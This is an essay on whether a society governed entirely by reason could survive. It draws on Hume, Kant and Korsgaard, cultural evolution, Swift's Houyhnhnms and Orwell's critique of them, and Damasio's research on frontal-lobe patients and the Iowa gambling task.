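# Could a Species or Society Governed Entirely by Reason Survive? The Adaptive Value of Non-Rational Beliefs

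## What "governed entirely by reason" means

Philosophers have long asked whether a species or a society could live by reason alone, and evolutionary biologists, anthropologists and psychologists have since taken up the question. It concerns the large part of human life that does not rest on argument, such as religion, ritual, taboo, loyalty and gut feeling. Some hold that people cannot do without these things, and that a population that gave them up would dwindle, fall apart or lose out to its neighbours. Others hold that people who saw the world accurately could get the same benefits by other means.

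A farming society of a few thousand people might decide to keep only the beliefs and customs it can justify. It would give up the harvest festival, since nobody can show that it improves the harvest. It would also give up fasting, swearing oaths on an ancestor's grave, and the unlucky days when no one may plant. It would keep the plough. Would the society still exist in two hundred years, and would its people live well?

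How many customs they keep depends on what they accept as a justification. If they demand an explanation of how each custom works, they will reject almost all of them. If they also accept a track record, they will keep many more, because people can have good evidence that a practice works without knowing why. On that basis, they might keep the festival for its effect on the villagers, even if it doesn't help the barley.

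Being unjustified is also different from being false. A *non-rational belief* is one that a person holds for some cause other than evidence, such as custom, fear or loyalty, and it may be true. A *misbelief* is a belief that is at least partly false, and a person can reasonably hold one when the evidence is misleading. So the villagers' purge of non-rational beliefs will probably remove some true beliefs and leave some false ones.

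### Believing well and choosing well

The word "rational" has two meanings. The essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), in *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*, describes them as improving the accuracy of one's beliefs and achieving one's values. In slightly stricter terms, *epistemic rationality* means holding beliefs only as strongly as the evidence supports them, and *instrumental rationality* means choosing the actions that best serve one's ends, given one's beliefs.

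Epistemic and practical rationality are connected, since what it makes sense to do depends partly on what it makes sense to believe. *Unifying Epistemic and Practical Rationality* gives the example of cooking someone dinner, which makes sense only if one has reason to think the guest will appreciate it. But a person can succeed at one kind of rationality and fail at the other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a woman who wants a gin and tonic reaches for a bottle of petrol that she believes is gin. Her choice fits her desire and her belief, but philosophers disagree about whether she has any reason to drink the mixture.

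A belief that fits the evidence can also do harm. In *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly (2002) describes an athlete who has overwhelming evidence that she is unlikely to do well. She believes it, as she should, and the belief makes her perform worse. She would do better with a more optimistic view, but she has no grounds for one.

Kelly separates the belief from the steps a person takes to acquire it. It might be rational for someone to make herself believe that she will win, for example by hypnosis, but the resulting belief would still be irrational. Other philosophers, including Richard Foley, hold that a belief can be rational, all things considered, if it serves the believer's goals, even when the evidence is against it. Both sides accept that following the evidence can conflict with pursuing one's goals, so "governed entirely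 by reason" is ambiguous. It could describe a being that always follows the evidence, even when this harms its goals, or one that always pursues its goals, even when this means misleading itself.

But the conflict is less common than it may seem. Kelly points out that a person can acquire a welcome belief by making it true, for example by taking up useful work so that she can think well of herself. A parent who lies awake wondering whether a child has arrived safely can call to find out. Someone could even investigate further only when the evidence looks gloomy, and still always believe exactly what the evidence supports at the time. The athlete can't avoid the conflict in these ways if all the evidence she can gather is bad.

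### Three rational beings

The discussion so far has not covered what the rational being wants, and people who argue about a life of pure reason tend to have quite different beings in mind.

The first case is a being with intellect but no desires of any kind, a *pure reasoner*. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume made the classic argument about such a being in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He says reasoning deals either with abstract relations, as in arithmetic, or with causes and effects. Arithmetic by itself moves nobody; a merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what will settle his debt. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another affects what I do only if I care about one of them. Reason can therefore direct an impulse but cannot produce one. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to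 be the slave of the passions". On his account, the pure reasoner could work out that a fire will reach its house in ten minutes, but it would have no motive to leave.

Not everyone accepts this. On a value-based theory, some things are worth pursuing whether or not anyone wants them. A madman who longs for nuclear war and presses the button to start it acts coherently but has no reason to do it. If that is right, the pure reasoner might recognise that its life is worth saving, though Hume denied that recognising this would be enough to make it act.

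The *selfish calculator* wants only its own comfort, safety and advantage, and pursues them by working out how best to get them. Many arguments that rational people would cheat their neighbours, or would not bother to raise children, are about this kind of being. Its selfishness is a separate assumption about what it wants, and does not follow from its rationality. Hume held that it is not contrary to reason for someone to choose their own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness.

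The *clear-sighted human* has ordinary attachments to children, friends, home and perhaps country, holds beliefs in proportion to the evidence, and makes choices that fit together. This demand for consistency is modest. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* gives the example of a person who believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. Consistency requires him to give up at least one of these beliefs but does not settle which. A clear-sighted person need not be cold. Yudkowsky counts other people among the things a rational person may value. If a child were on a railway line, he writes, running away would be "the self-benefiting thing to do", but he hopes that he would at least try to drag the child clear. He rejects the popular notion that a rational person behaves like Mr Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star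 Trek*.

Hume also offers an explanation for why people confuse these figures. He says that some desires, including benevolence, love of life and kindness to children, are so calm that they hardly feel like desires, so people mistake them for reason. Anyone who finds it easy to imagine a pure reasoner feeding its young has probably given it some of these calm desires without noticing.

An argument that one of these beings could not survive may not apply to the others. If the pure reasoner would starve for lack of motives, a clear-sighted mother might not, because she has motives. If selfish calculators would ruin a common pasture, people who care about their neighbours might still preserve it. Arguments for survival are limited in the same way. The good sense of the clear-sighted human does not show that a village of calculators would hold together.

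The clear-sighted human is the hardest of the three to argue against, but there are at least two arguments to make. One starts from Hume's remark that desires can depend on beliefs. I long for a fruit because I think it delicious, and if you convince me that it is not, I stop longing for it. Some attachments may work like that. A man who tends his ancestors' land because he believes they are watching may no longer mind selling it once he stops believing this. How much of ordinary human attachment would disappear in the same way is a question of fact that definitions cannot answer.

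A being governed entirely by reason need not be all-knowing, and no real one could be. Yudkowsky admits that nobody can do the full calculations that ideal rationality requires for most real problems. *Limits to Reason*, a blog post by Watson (2017), asks whether dogs would be better off reasoning out their lives without their instincts and the customs of the pack. They would probably choose poor goals and even worse ways to reach them, and Watson thinks humans are about as far from perfect rationality as dogs are. The comparison is loose, since humans, unlike dogs, can study their own mistakes, but it still gives a clear-sighted human a reason to trust some habits that nobody has worked out from first principles.

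### Survival, flourishing and what evolution favours

A society is *viable* if it can maintain its population, feed itself, hold together and withstand rivals over generations. Its members may die out or scatter, stop caring enough to keep it going, or turn on one another, or a stronger neighbour may absorb it. A society *flourishes* if its members lead lives that are good for them. Whether a society would survive is a separate question from whether it would flourish, since a miserable society can last for centuries and a contented one can dwindle because it has too few children.

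Biologists measure success more narrowly, by *fitness*, which is expected success in leaving descendants. The modern view also counts the help an individual gives to relatives, in proportion to how closely they are related. When individuals differ in ways their offspring inherit, the variants that leave more offspring spread. *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of finches that live among nut-bearing trees. Those whose beaks crack nuts better tend to live long enough to breed, so the next generation has more such beaks.

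An *adaptation* is a trait that exists because it raised the fitness of those who had it. A *by-product* is a trait that exists because it comes along with an adaptation, whether or not it is useful itself. The whiteness of bones is a by-product of their calcium, which selection presumably favoured for its strength. According to Buss and colleagues, to show that a trait is an adaptation, researchers must find features so complex, reliable and well suited to some problem that chance or a side effect is an improbable explanation. That standard is hard for a belief or ritual to meet, and some scholars think religion itself is a by-product of mental habits that evolved for other purposes.

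A trait that evolved is therefore not necessarily useful now. It may have been a by-product, or it may have spread by chance. Biologists still disagree about how much of evolution selection explains, and the pluralists described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* give weight to historical chance and to limits on how organisms can develop. Even a genuine adaptation need only have helped "during the period of its evolution", as Buss and colleagues put it, and conditions change. *Evolved to be irrational?* (Blancke and De Smedt, 2013) notes that people are warier of spiders than of cars, although cars are much more dangerous in most lives today. An adaptation also need not make anyone happy or safe. Bright plumage, for example, helps a bird win mates but also draws predators.

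The inference also fails in the other direction. A by-product can be useful, as a lamp's heat is for warming hands, so showing that a custom began as a side effect does not show that people can safely drop it.

Beliefs and customs also change through *cultural evolution*, in which people copy them from one another and some variants spread while others die out. In *Cultural Evolution*, Mesoudi (2024) counts as culture anything that people learn from one another, from skills to institutional rules. Genes come only from parents, but people can learn customs from teachers, friends, strangers or books, and copying within a generation speeds up change. People tend to copy the majority and those with prestige, and Mesoudi mentions models in which copying prestigious people leads to ever grander displays, such as enormous mansions. A custom may therefore be common because admired people practised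 it, and its age alone is weak evidence that it benefits anyone.

### Useful to whom?

A belief that is called useful may benefit the individual believer, as the athlete's optimism would if she could manage it. It may instead benefit the group. Suppose a village believes that drawing more than one's share from the well brings disgrace. Each household would do better to ignore the rule while the others kept it, but all of them would suffer if everyone ignored it. Or the belief may benefit nobody but still spread easily. The clearest example is a chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who doesn't copy it.

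Scholars have explained the European witch persecutions in all of these ways except, perhaps, as a benefit to the ordinary believer. Between about 1430 and 1750, the authorities executed tens of thousands of people for a crime that did not exist. Hofhuis and Boudry (2019) review the explanations in *‘Viral’ Hunts?*. The anthropologist Marvin Harris thought the system was too well designed to be an accident and concluded that its hidden beneficiaries were the rich, because the poor turned their anger on witches instead of their rulers. Other scholars, borrowing from studies of non-Western peoples, proposed that the community benefited because attacking a common enemy released tensions and marked moral boundaries.

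Hofhuis and Boudry argue that neither gained. They point to the beliefs that made up the idea of the witch. Courts could use torture because witchcraft was an exceptional crime, and torture produced confessions. Witches supposedly met at night gatherings, so each confessed witch had accomplices to name. They supposedly flew there, so the accomplices could live many miles away. Each trial therefore tended to start others. Nobody had to plan this. Versions of the belief that happened to produce more trials spread further, and the trials seemed to confirm the belief.

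The argument depends on a finding shared by many historians that the persecutors sincerely feared witches and that no one seems to have profited much. If some group did profit, the argument is weaker. Most researchers on cultural evolution are also wary of the idea behind it, Richard Dawkins's proposal that "memes", or items of culture, can spread at their carriers' expense, as some genes do. *Parasites of the Mind* (Boudry and Hofhuis, 2018) itself applies the idea only to certain systems of misbelief, and does not count a custom as a parasite merely because it lowers fitness. For example, a couple who have one child so that they can travel leave fewer descendants, but they may be getting exactly what they want.

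Benefit to the group is disputed because evolutionary biologists typically reject explanations of cooperation that rest on selection between groups. Mesoudi reports that some researchers think culture is an exception, because conformity and norm-following create favourable conditions for such selection. Conformity keeps neighbouring groups different, and selection between groups requires those differences.

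The farming people lose nothing, and may save lives, if their purge removes a belief that served only its own spread. But if they drop a belief that kept the well from running dry, each household gains at first and the village later runs short of water, unless they find a replacement.

Critics of a life governed entirely by reason argue that, over many generations, selection among people and customs has kept the non-rational beliefs that motivate people, make them trustworthy and lead them to have children, and that these beliefs work only on people who really hold them. Defenders argue that the benefit comes from what the beliefs lead people to do, so clear-sighted people who understood this could give up the false beliefs and keep the behaviour through affection, agreements and enforceable rules. The two sides disagree about whether a benefit can survive people's knowing where it comes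 from. Some benefits don't depend on belief, as when a fence keeps goats in whatever the farmer thinks of it, but an oath on an ancestor's grave may not bind a man who thinks the ancestor is simply dead.

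## Swift's rational horses: a society without passions

The best-known picture of a whole society living by reason comes from a satire, Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* (1726). Its narrator, the sea captain Lemuel Gulliver, is stranded in a remote country ruled by horses called Houyhnhnms. They talk, build wooden houses, reap oats and send representatives to a council every four years. Their maxim is "to cultivate reason, and to be wholly governed by it". They share the country with the Yahoos, dirty and quarrelsome animals with human bodies, whom they use to pull loads. Gulliver lives for three years in the household of a horse he calls his master, and comes to admire the Houyhnhnms above all human beings.

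A novel can't show that such a society would last, because the author decides what happens. Swift gives his horses no diseases, no contact with other nations and a natural inclination to virtue. But the text, reproduced on the literary site Luminarium, describes their customs in enough detail for a reader to ask what purpose each one serves and whether reason alone could have led the horses to want it.

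### Reason without opinion

Among the horses, reason "strikes you with immediate conviction". Gulliver's master can hardly understand the word "opinion", because he thinks a rational creature affirms or denies only what it is certain of. He laughs at European science for valuing other people's guesses. The obvious benefit of this custom is that the horses have almost no quarrels.

It is an odd model of good thinking, though, because beliefs held as strongly as the evidence supports are usually less than certain. A farmer who waited to be certain of the weather would never cut his oats. In practice the horses rely on likelihoods. One speaker at the council finds much truth in an old tradition about where the Yahoos came from, and others fear what Gulliver might do.

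Agreeing about the facts would not make the Houyhnhnms agree about what to do. Two villagers who know exactly how much water is in the well can still fight over it. When one Houyhnhnm district runs short of hay, the others supply it by unanimous consent, so they must all care whether distant horses go hungry. They can work out by reasoning where the hay is short, but Swift says the caring comes from nature, which gave them "a general disposition to all virtues".

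### Marriage, foals and death

Among the horses, parents and friends arrange marriages. They match colours to avoid a disagreeable mixture, and look for strength in the male and beauty in the female, so that the race does not degenerate. The horses do not court, and their language has no words for courtship. Choosing mates for a purpose is means-and-ends reasoning, but it requires some idea of what a good horse is, and a preference for certain colours is a matter of taste. The young couple regard marriage as one of the necessary actions of a rational being, but they accept the match out of custom, because "it is what they see done every day".

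Couples of the upper breed have one foal of each sex and then stop mating. If a foal dies they have another, and if the mother is too old, a second couple gives them a foal and has another to replace it. A family with two males exchanges one with a family that has two females. These rules are meant to keep the country from filling up, since two surviving foals replace two parents. Servants may have three foals of each sex, and if every servant couple raised all six, the number of servants would triple each generation. Swift doesn't explain how the horses avoid this. Horses that want a steady population can calculate the quota, but calculation can't make them want a next generation at all, and the Victorian writer Benjamin Kidd later based a case against reason on that gap.

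The horses feel no fondness for their own foals. They bring them up carefully out of reason, and Gulliver sees his master show a neighbour's young the same affection as his own. The education is strict, with oats only on certain days until the age of eighteen and races over stony hills that end in a plunge into a pond. The horses say they love the whole species by nature and use reason only to single out individuals of superior virtue, so the affection that makes any foal worth rearing comes from nature.

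Impartial parenting would be unlikely to last among real animals. A parent that fed its own young first would usually leave more descendants, and if the young inherited the tendency, favouritism would spread. The quota happens to protect the horses from this, because a couple with extra oats still can't have a third foal, and foals seldom die.

The Houyhnhnms die of old age at about seventy or seventy-five. About ten days before they die, they visit their neighbours by sledge to say goodbye, as if setting out on a journey. Their friends show neither joy nor grief. One mare arrives late for a visit and explains that her husband died that morning and she had to ask her servants where to put the body. She is as cheerful as the rest of the company, and dies about three months later. This calm spares the horses much pain, but it's hard to see what argument would produce it, since a grieving widow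 isn't mistaken about the facts.

### The council and the Yahoos

The horses have only ever had one debate, about whether to exterminate the Yahoos. The speakers in favour say that the Yahoos suck the cows' milk, kill the cats and trample the oats, and call them the filthiest and ugliest animals that nature ever made. One of them argues that the Yahoos can't be native to the country, because nobody could hate a native animal as violently as the horses hate them.

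Gulliver's master proposes a compromise based on Gulliver's account of Europeans castrating horses to tame them. If the Houyhnhnms did this to young Yahoos, the species would die out within an age without any killing. Meanwhile, the Houyhnhnms could breed asses, which can work at five years old, while Yahoos can't until twelve. The master had felt what Swift calls "noble resentment" when he first heard of the European practice, but he now recommends it for another species. Swift doesn't report what the council decided.

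In their debate, the horses reason well about means, comparing killing with castration and Yahoos with asses. They want to be rid of the Yahoos partly because of the damage the Yahoos do and partly out of disgust. The horses' benevolence extends to their whole race but no further, and no fact they have discovered requires that limit.

The same council takes offence that the master treats Gulliver almost as a horse, which it calls "not agreeable to reason or nature, nor a thing ever heard of before". The master must either put Gulliver to work with the other Yahoos or tell him to swim home. The horses who know Gulliver reject putting him to work, because he has some reason and might lead the Yahoos on night raids against the cattle. They have little evidence for this. The master had let Gulliver walk among the herds because he was sure that Gulliver hated the Yahoos too much to be corrupted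 by them. Creatures who claim to follow reason rather than habit also have little reason to object to a friendship just because it is new.

### Hume's argument

Thirteen years after Swift's book appeared, Hume's *Treatise* offered grounds for thinking that no creature could live as the horses claim to. In Hume's example, a merchant adds up an account only because he wants to pay a debt, and reasoning of any kind moves only people who already care about something. Hume also argues that reason alone cannot hold back a passion, because only a contrary impulse can resist an impulse, and reason alone produces none.

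Hume thinks that when people speak of reason struggling with passion, they are really describing two passions. He also argues that a passion doesn't represent anything. A man's anger, he says, no more refers to some other object than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. Only things that represent the world can be true or false, so a passion can't contradict the truth and, strictly, is never unreasonable. People may call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when it leads them to choose means that won't work, but the fault then lies in the belief. This is why he notoriously claims that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched is not going against reason. The comparison with thirst is strained, because people are usually angry with someone about something, but the argument about impulses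 doesn't depend on it.

On this account, the widow's grief would have been no less rational than her cheerfulness. Most of what ordinarily moves a Houyhnhnm is benevolence, love of life and kindness to children, which Hume counts among the calm desires. He says that what we call strength of mind is the victory of calm passions over violent ones, so he would say that the horses have passions and that the calm ones nearly always win. Swift's text fits this quite well. Gulliver says that the horses' wants and passions are "fewer than among us", not that they have none, and a servant horse, the sorrel nag, loves him and calls out from the shore as he sails away.

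### The Kantian reply

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant thought reason could do more than Hume did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, he held that moral requirements rest on a standard of rationality, the Categorical Imperative, which doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Its best-known form is to act only on a principle that you could will everyone to follow. Borrowing money on a false promise to repay fails this test, because if everyone did it, nobody would lend on a promise.

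Mirolevska's *A Man's no Horse* quotes a similar argument about lying from the master horse. He says that speech exists so that we can understand one another and receive information, and that anyone who says "the thing which was not" defeats that purpose. A follower of Hume can answer that the lie serves the liar's own purpose very well. A Kantian will say that the lie works only because other people tell the truth, and that a rational being cannot make an exception of itself. They disagree about whether understanding this could by itself stop a liar who doesn't care about anyone else.

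In *Skepticism about practical reason*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1986) argues that Hume's point about motives cannot settle the matter. She separates the doubt that reason can tell us what to do, beyond the means to things we already want, from the doubt that it could move us even if it did. She claims that the second doubt has no force of its own because it always presupposes the first.

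Her argument, as Paul Russell sets it out in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, is that a reason must be able to move people in so far as they are rational, and rage, grief or illness can stop them from being so. Someone unmoved by a moral reason may therefore be failing to respond to a sound one. The same failure occurs with means and ends, since we can imagine a creature that works out how to get what it wants and is not moved by the conclusion. So taking the means to one's own ends already requires a readiness to act on reasoning, which Hume takes for granted. If he allows that readiness for means, he needs a separate argument to rule it out for ends. His case then depends on his starting point, that reasoning can only compare ideas or trace causes and effects.

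Korsgaard argues that a rational person needs no special mechanism to act on a reason, just as they need none to believe the conclusion of a sound argument. Russell objects that a belief doesn't set a body in motion, and he asks how reason could do so without any desire. He compares this to asking how flames light anything, which is a different question from why a flame failed to light a damp object. In his view, Korsgaard explains why reasons sometimes fail to move people, but when they succeed, she says only that rational people are moved by reasons.

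Korsgaard also objects that irrational action is impossible on the view held by Hume's followers. If people always do what they expect will best satisfy their desires, and rationality consists in doing so, then nobody ever acts irrationally. Neil Sinhababu, in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality* (2012), replies that people act on the immediate pull of their desires, which can differ from how strongly they want things in general. Someone can therefore give in to the cake in front of her and act irrationally by her own standards.

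The dispute remains open. Michael Huemer thinks that moral judgments can motivate people without any desire, but in *Moral Motivation* he still calls the view he opposes "the leading theory of action". Studies of patients who have lost much of their emotion but can still reason provide more direct evidence than Swift's horses.

If Hume is right, a pure reasoner is helpless, so the Houyhnhnms are not pure reasoners. If Kant is right, reason could require the horses to tell the truth, help strangers and perhaps bring up foals for whom they feel nothing, but it would not tell them to prefer certain colours. Gulliver, who can reason, might also object under Kant's principle to how the council treated him.

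### Ideal or satire?

Readers disagree about what Swift thought of his horses. The critic James Clifford divided these readers into a "hard" school and a "soft" one. The unsigned essay *The Houyhnhnms As a Moral Ideal For Humans* explains that, in his terms, hard critics believe the horses represent some sort of ideal, while soft critics believe Swift is satirising a false one.

Swift's own remarks fit both the hard and the soft reading. In 1725 he wrote to the poet Alexander Pope that he had material to disprove the definition of man as a rational animal and show that man is only capable of reason. Mirolevska points out that logic textbooks with this definition used the horse as their example of an animal without reason, so making horses the rational species was a deliberate insult. Hard critics can take the letter to mean that people fall short of the horses, while soft critics can take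 it to mean that people should stop trying to be like them.

The soft school's best evidence is how Gulliver behaves when he gets home. His wife embraces him and he faints for almost an hour. For a year he can't bear his family's presence, and he spends at least four hours a day talking to two horses in his stable. Don Pedro, the Portuguese captain who rescued him, had fed him, clothed him and lent him money for the passage. The critic Kathleen Williams contrasts Gulliver's behaviour with Don Pedro's generosity and concludes that the life of reason is inadequate by human standards. Swift's first biographer, John Boyle, had complained in 1751 that the horses deserve no credit for acting well, because they are incapable of doing wrong.

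Eugene Hammond defends the horses in *Nature-Reason-Justice in Utopia and Gulliver's Travels* (1982). He reports both criticisms and accepts that the complaints of coldness have some truth, but thinks critics misread the word "reason". The Stoics, philosophers of ancient Greece and Rome, believed that a single good spirit runs through nature and through every mind. Using one's reason meant recognising that spirit's law, which includes fellowship with one's neighbours. The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, a Stoic, wrote that right reason and justice do not differ at all. Hammond argues that Houyhnhnm reason is of this kind, and that the "passion and interest" it excludes are forms of selfishness. On this reading, the horses are using reason when they show hospitality and visit dying friends.

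Denis Donoghue takes neither side. In *The brainwashing of Lemuel Gulliver* he calls the irony of the fourth voyage unstable, meaning that a reader who sees through Gulliver finds no secure position to adopt instead.

Hammond's reading is more useful than the soft reading for the question of survival, because the soft reading concerns whether humans could flourish in a life like the horses' and leaves open whether creatures suited to it would die out. If Hammond is right, the horses' reason already contains the ends that Hume says reason can't supply. But a farming village that threw out every custom it couldn't justify would not acquire Stoic fellowship by doing so.

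### Orwell's charge

George Orwell objected to the Houyhnhnms' society on political grounds in the magazine *Polemic* in 1946. He thought they had reached the highest stage of totalitarian organisation, at which everyone conforms so completely that they need no police force. Laws forbid particular acts and leave people free to be eccentric in other ways. Without laws, public opinion is the only judge of behaviour, and Orwell thought it less tolerant than any legal system because social animals have such a strong urge to conform. He argued that people who believe they are ruled by love or reason will press one another to think and behave alike.

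Gulliver's expulsion supports him. The council can only "exhort", not command, because the horses believe that a person who disobeys reason gives up the claim to be a rational creature. This leaves no respectable way to refuse. The master would have been content to keep Gulliver for life and puts off carrying out the decision, but his neighbours press him every day until he gives in. His delay is evidence against Hammond, who says that there is no conflict whatever in the horses' country and compares the master's will to a flower that turns with the sun.

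Orwell goes too far on other points. He says that the horses are free of love, friendship, curiosity, fear and sorrow. Swift makes friendship one of their two chief virtues, though they extend it to everyone. The nag loves Gulliver, and the master comes down to the shore to see the canoe partly out of curiosity. The horses can also disagree openly. The council reopens an old debate about the Yahoos, and the master offers his own proposal without disgrace. He gets into difficulty only when he acts against the others' decision.

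It is also unclear how many horses share in the agreement. The servants belong to an inferior breed and have half the grazing time of their masters. VoegelinView's *What Makes us Human* explains that colour marks rank, with bay, dapple-grey and black horses above white, sorrel and iron-grey ones. Swift records no servant's view of this arrangement. The nag, one of the servants, helps build the canoe that takes Gulliver away.

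Orwell's complaint that the society is static holds up better. The horses have no writing and no iron, and their astronomy goes no further than eclipses. Orwell says that they maintain their numbers and train their young only so that the same process may continue, and that their reason is "really a desire for death". That is unfair, because they take such trouble to replace a lost foal. They also seem to enjoy their lives, and Gulliver describes conversations in which every speaker is pleased and pleases the others. But they show little interest in doing anything differently, apart from the master's plan for castration, which he defends by saying that there is no shame in learning from brutes.

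A static society can last as long as its surroundings stay the same, and Swift hints that the Houyhnhnms' surroundings will change. Don Pedro has met a Dutch skipper who claimed to have landed in an unknown country south of New Holland (Australia) and seen a horse driving animals like Yahoos. Gulliver admits that the Houyhnhnms know nothing of war, especially missiles. He trusts that their prudence, unanimity, fearlessness and love of their country would make up for it, though love of country is a passion. He also describes how colonists seize a country from people who have welcomed them, and decides not to report his discovery to the government. By then the council has sent him away, though he was the only creature in the country who knew what European ships and armies could do, and the country's safety depends partly on his silence.

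## Patients who reason well and decide badly

Swift's fictional horses combine calm feelings with sound judgement, but neurologists have met people who became unusually calm after damage to the front of the brain and whose judgement collapsed at the same time. The best known is a man whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio calls Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Paul Eslinger and Damasio had described the case in 1985 under the initials EVR.

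Elliot was in his thirties, with a wife, children and a good job, when he began to have severe headaches. A tumour the size of a small orange was pressing on both his frontal lobes from below. Surgeons removed it, along with the brain tissue it had damaged. Most of the lost tissue was in the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, the underside and inner surface of the frontal lobes, and the loss went deeper on the right side.

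His speech, movement and memory were as good as before, but he now needed prompting to get ready for work. When sorting a client's papers, he might spend the whole day reading one of them, or an afternoon wondering whether to sort them by date or size. His employer dismissed him, and so did later ones. He ignored his friends' warnings, put all his savings into a scheme with a disreputable partner, and went bankrupt. His marriage ended, as did a second one that his family had opposed. By the time Damasio met him, he was living in the custody of a sibling, and officials had refused him disability payments because he seemed perfectly able.

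He also did well on laboratory tests. He scored in the superior range on intelligence tests and easily passed a card-sorting test that most patients with frontal damage fail, in which the examiner changes the rule without warning. Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver gave him social problems, such as how to keep a spouse from getting angry about a broken flower pot, or what might happen if a bank teller handed someone too much money. Elliot did as well as healthy people, and better on some of these tasks. After one session, having listed plenty of workable options, he smiled and added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" Most of the tests had asked him only to list options or predict results. In ordinary life he also had to choose an option and then deal with how other people responded.

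Damasio eventually noticed that Elliot described his own ruin with detachment, much as Swift's widowed mare reports her husband's death. After looking at pictures of burning houses and drowning people, Elliot said that subjects that had once stirred him no longer did. Damasio's group then looked for the same pattern in other people with this kind of damage. By the time he wrote the book, they had studied twelve patients, and all of them had flat emotions and made poor decisions. This doesn't prove that one caused the other, since a single injury can damage two neighbouring systems.

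### Feelings as markers

Damasio's explanation is the *somatic-marker hypothesis*, named after the Greek word for body. Suppose a business owner could win a valuable client who is also the arch-enemy of her best friend. To decide by calculation alone, she would have to estimate the profit over several years, the value of the friendship, and how quickly she would get over losing it, then convert these into a common measure. She would have to repeat this for every way of handling a meeting with the client. Damasio thinks nobody can hold so many intermediate results in mind, and that she would either take far too long or lose track and give up.

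On his hypothesis, before she starts to calculate, she pictures her friend finding out and gets an unpleasant feeling in her gut. The feeling draws her attention to that outcome and may make her drop the option at once, which leaves fewer for her to reason about. A pleasant feeling can instead keep her to a plan that hurts now but benefits her later. People acquire most of these markers by experience, especially in childhood. When an act leads to punishment and a painful bodily state, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex links the act to that state, and thinking of the act later brings back some of the pain. The marker need not be conscious, and in adults the brain may imitate the bodily state without involving the body.

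Emotion therefore shortens the process of choosing, but people still reason afterward. Another of Damasio's patients had lost this emotional shortcut. Damasio offered him two dates for his next visit, a few days apart. The patient went through his other engagements and the likely weather for nearly half an hour, until Damasio told him to come on the second date. He said "That's fine" and left.

The patient considered only relevant things, but he did badly by the standard of instrumental rationality, because the choice of date didn't matter enough to justify half an hour of thought. A better reasoner would have seen this and tossed a coin. Damasio thinks most of us would see it because the waste of time, and the thought of other people watching, would feel bad. A being without feelings might instead estimate whether further thought was worthwhile, but it would have to do so quickly or it would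 have the same problem.

### The gambling task

For years, researchers had no laboratory test that could detect what was wrong with these patients. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced one, now called the Iowa gambling task. The player receives a loan of $2,000 in play money and draws cards one at a time from four decks, trying to make as much money as possible. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. The player doesn't know the penalties in advance, or that the game will stop after 100 cards.

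| Deck | Pay per card | Pay for ten cards | Penalties in ten cards | Net for ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $1,000 | $1,250, frequent and smaller | –$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,000 | $1,250, rare and larger | –$250 |
| C | $50 | $500 | $250, frequent and smaller | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $500 | $250, rare and larger | +$250 |

Decks A and B, which look generous, lose an average of $25 a card, while the more modest C and D gain $25. A player who drew 100 cards from A and B would lose $2,500 on average, more than the whole loan.

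The 44 healthy players tried all the decks, favoured A and B for a while, and then moved to C and D. Elliot and six similar patients also tried all the decks but kept going back to A and B. Nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, several of whom had poor memories, played like the healthy group. Elliot retook the test three times over about seven months and did no better, whereas healthy players improved with practice.

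Bechara and colleagues chose the seven patients partly because they already made bad decisions in daily life, so the results can't show how often this kind of damage impairs decisions. A later study of 344 patients, cited in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017), found that poor scores on the task were most strongly associated with damage to that region. Several other studies found that damage to the upper outer part of the frontal lobes also lowers scores, probably because it weakens planning and other general abilities.

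To test whether the patients were greedy for the $100 cards or indifferent to penalties, Bechara and colleagues tried a version in which the penalties came at once and the rewards later. The patients seemed put off by the immediate penalties, even though the rewards would have made up for them. In the original game, too, they left a deck after a heavy loss, as healthy players do, but soon returned. The researchers concluded that the patients respond to whatever is immediate and neglect what comes after it. Such patients act more like impulsive people than like beings governed by reason.

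### What the players knew

In a later experiment, reported in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) measured the players' skin conductance, which rises with sweating and so indicates arousal. They also paused the game at intervals to ask the players what they thought was going on. Healthy players began to sweat before reaching for a risky deck, and began to prefer the good decks, before they could say which were good. On average they had a hunch by about the fiftieth card and could explain the game by about the eightieth. The patients never sweated in advance, and several of them worked out which decks were bad but went on choosing them. Bechara and colleagues argued that unconscious feeling guides choice before knowledge does, and that knowledge may not be enough without it.

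Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players had known more than they said, because the 1997 team had asked them to say all they knew about the game and people often keep tentative ideas to themselves. Maia and McClelland instead asked 20 students to rate each deck, estimate its average result and name the one they would keep if they could have only one. At every pause from the twentieth card on, most of the students knew that one of the two best decks was best. They named a good deck more reliably than they drew from one. Nearly all those who chose well could also justify their choice with figures, and one woman whose figures didn't justify hers gave a sound reason in words. A second group of 20, asked the original questions, gave much the same results as in 1997, so those questions were probably too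 vague to reveal what the players knew.

Maia and McClelland also redefined a good choice as one favored by the results that player had seen so far. The order of the cards is fixed, and decks A and B really do produce better results early in the game, so a player who followed the evidence would begin by preferring them. This suggests that the patients may instead have failed because they formed a reasonable first impression and couldn't unlearn it.

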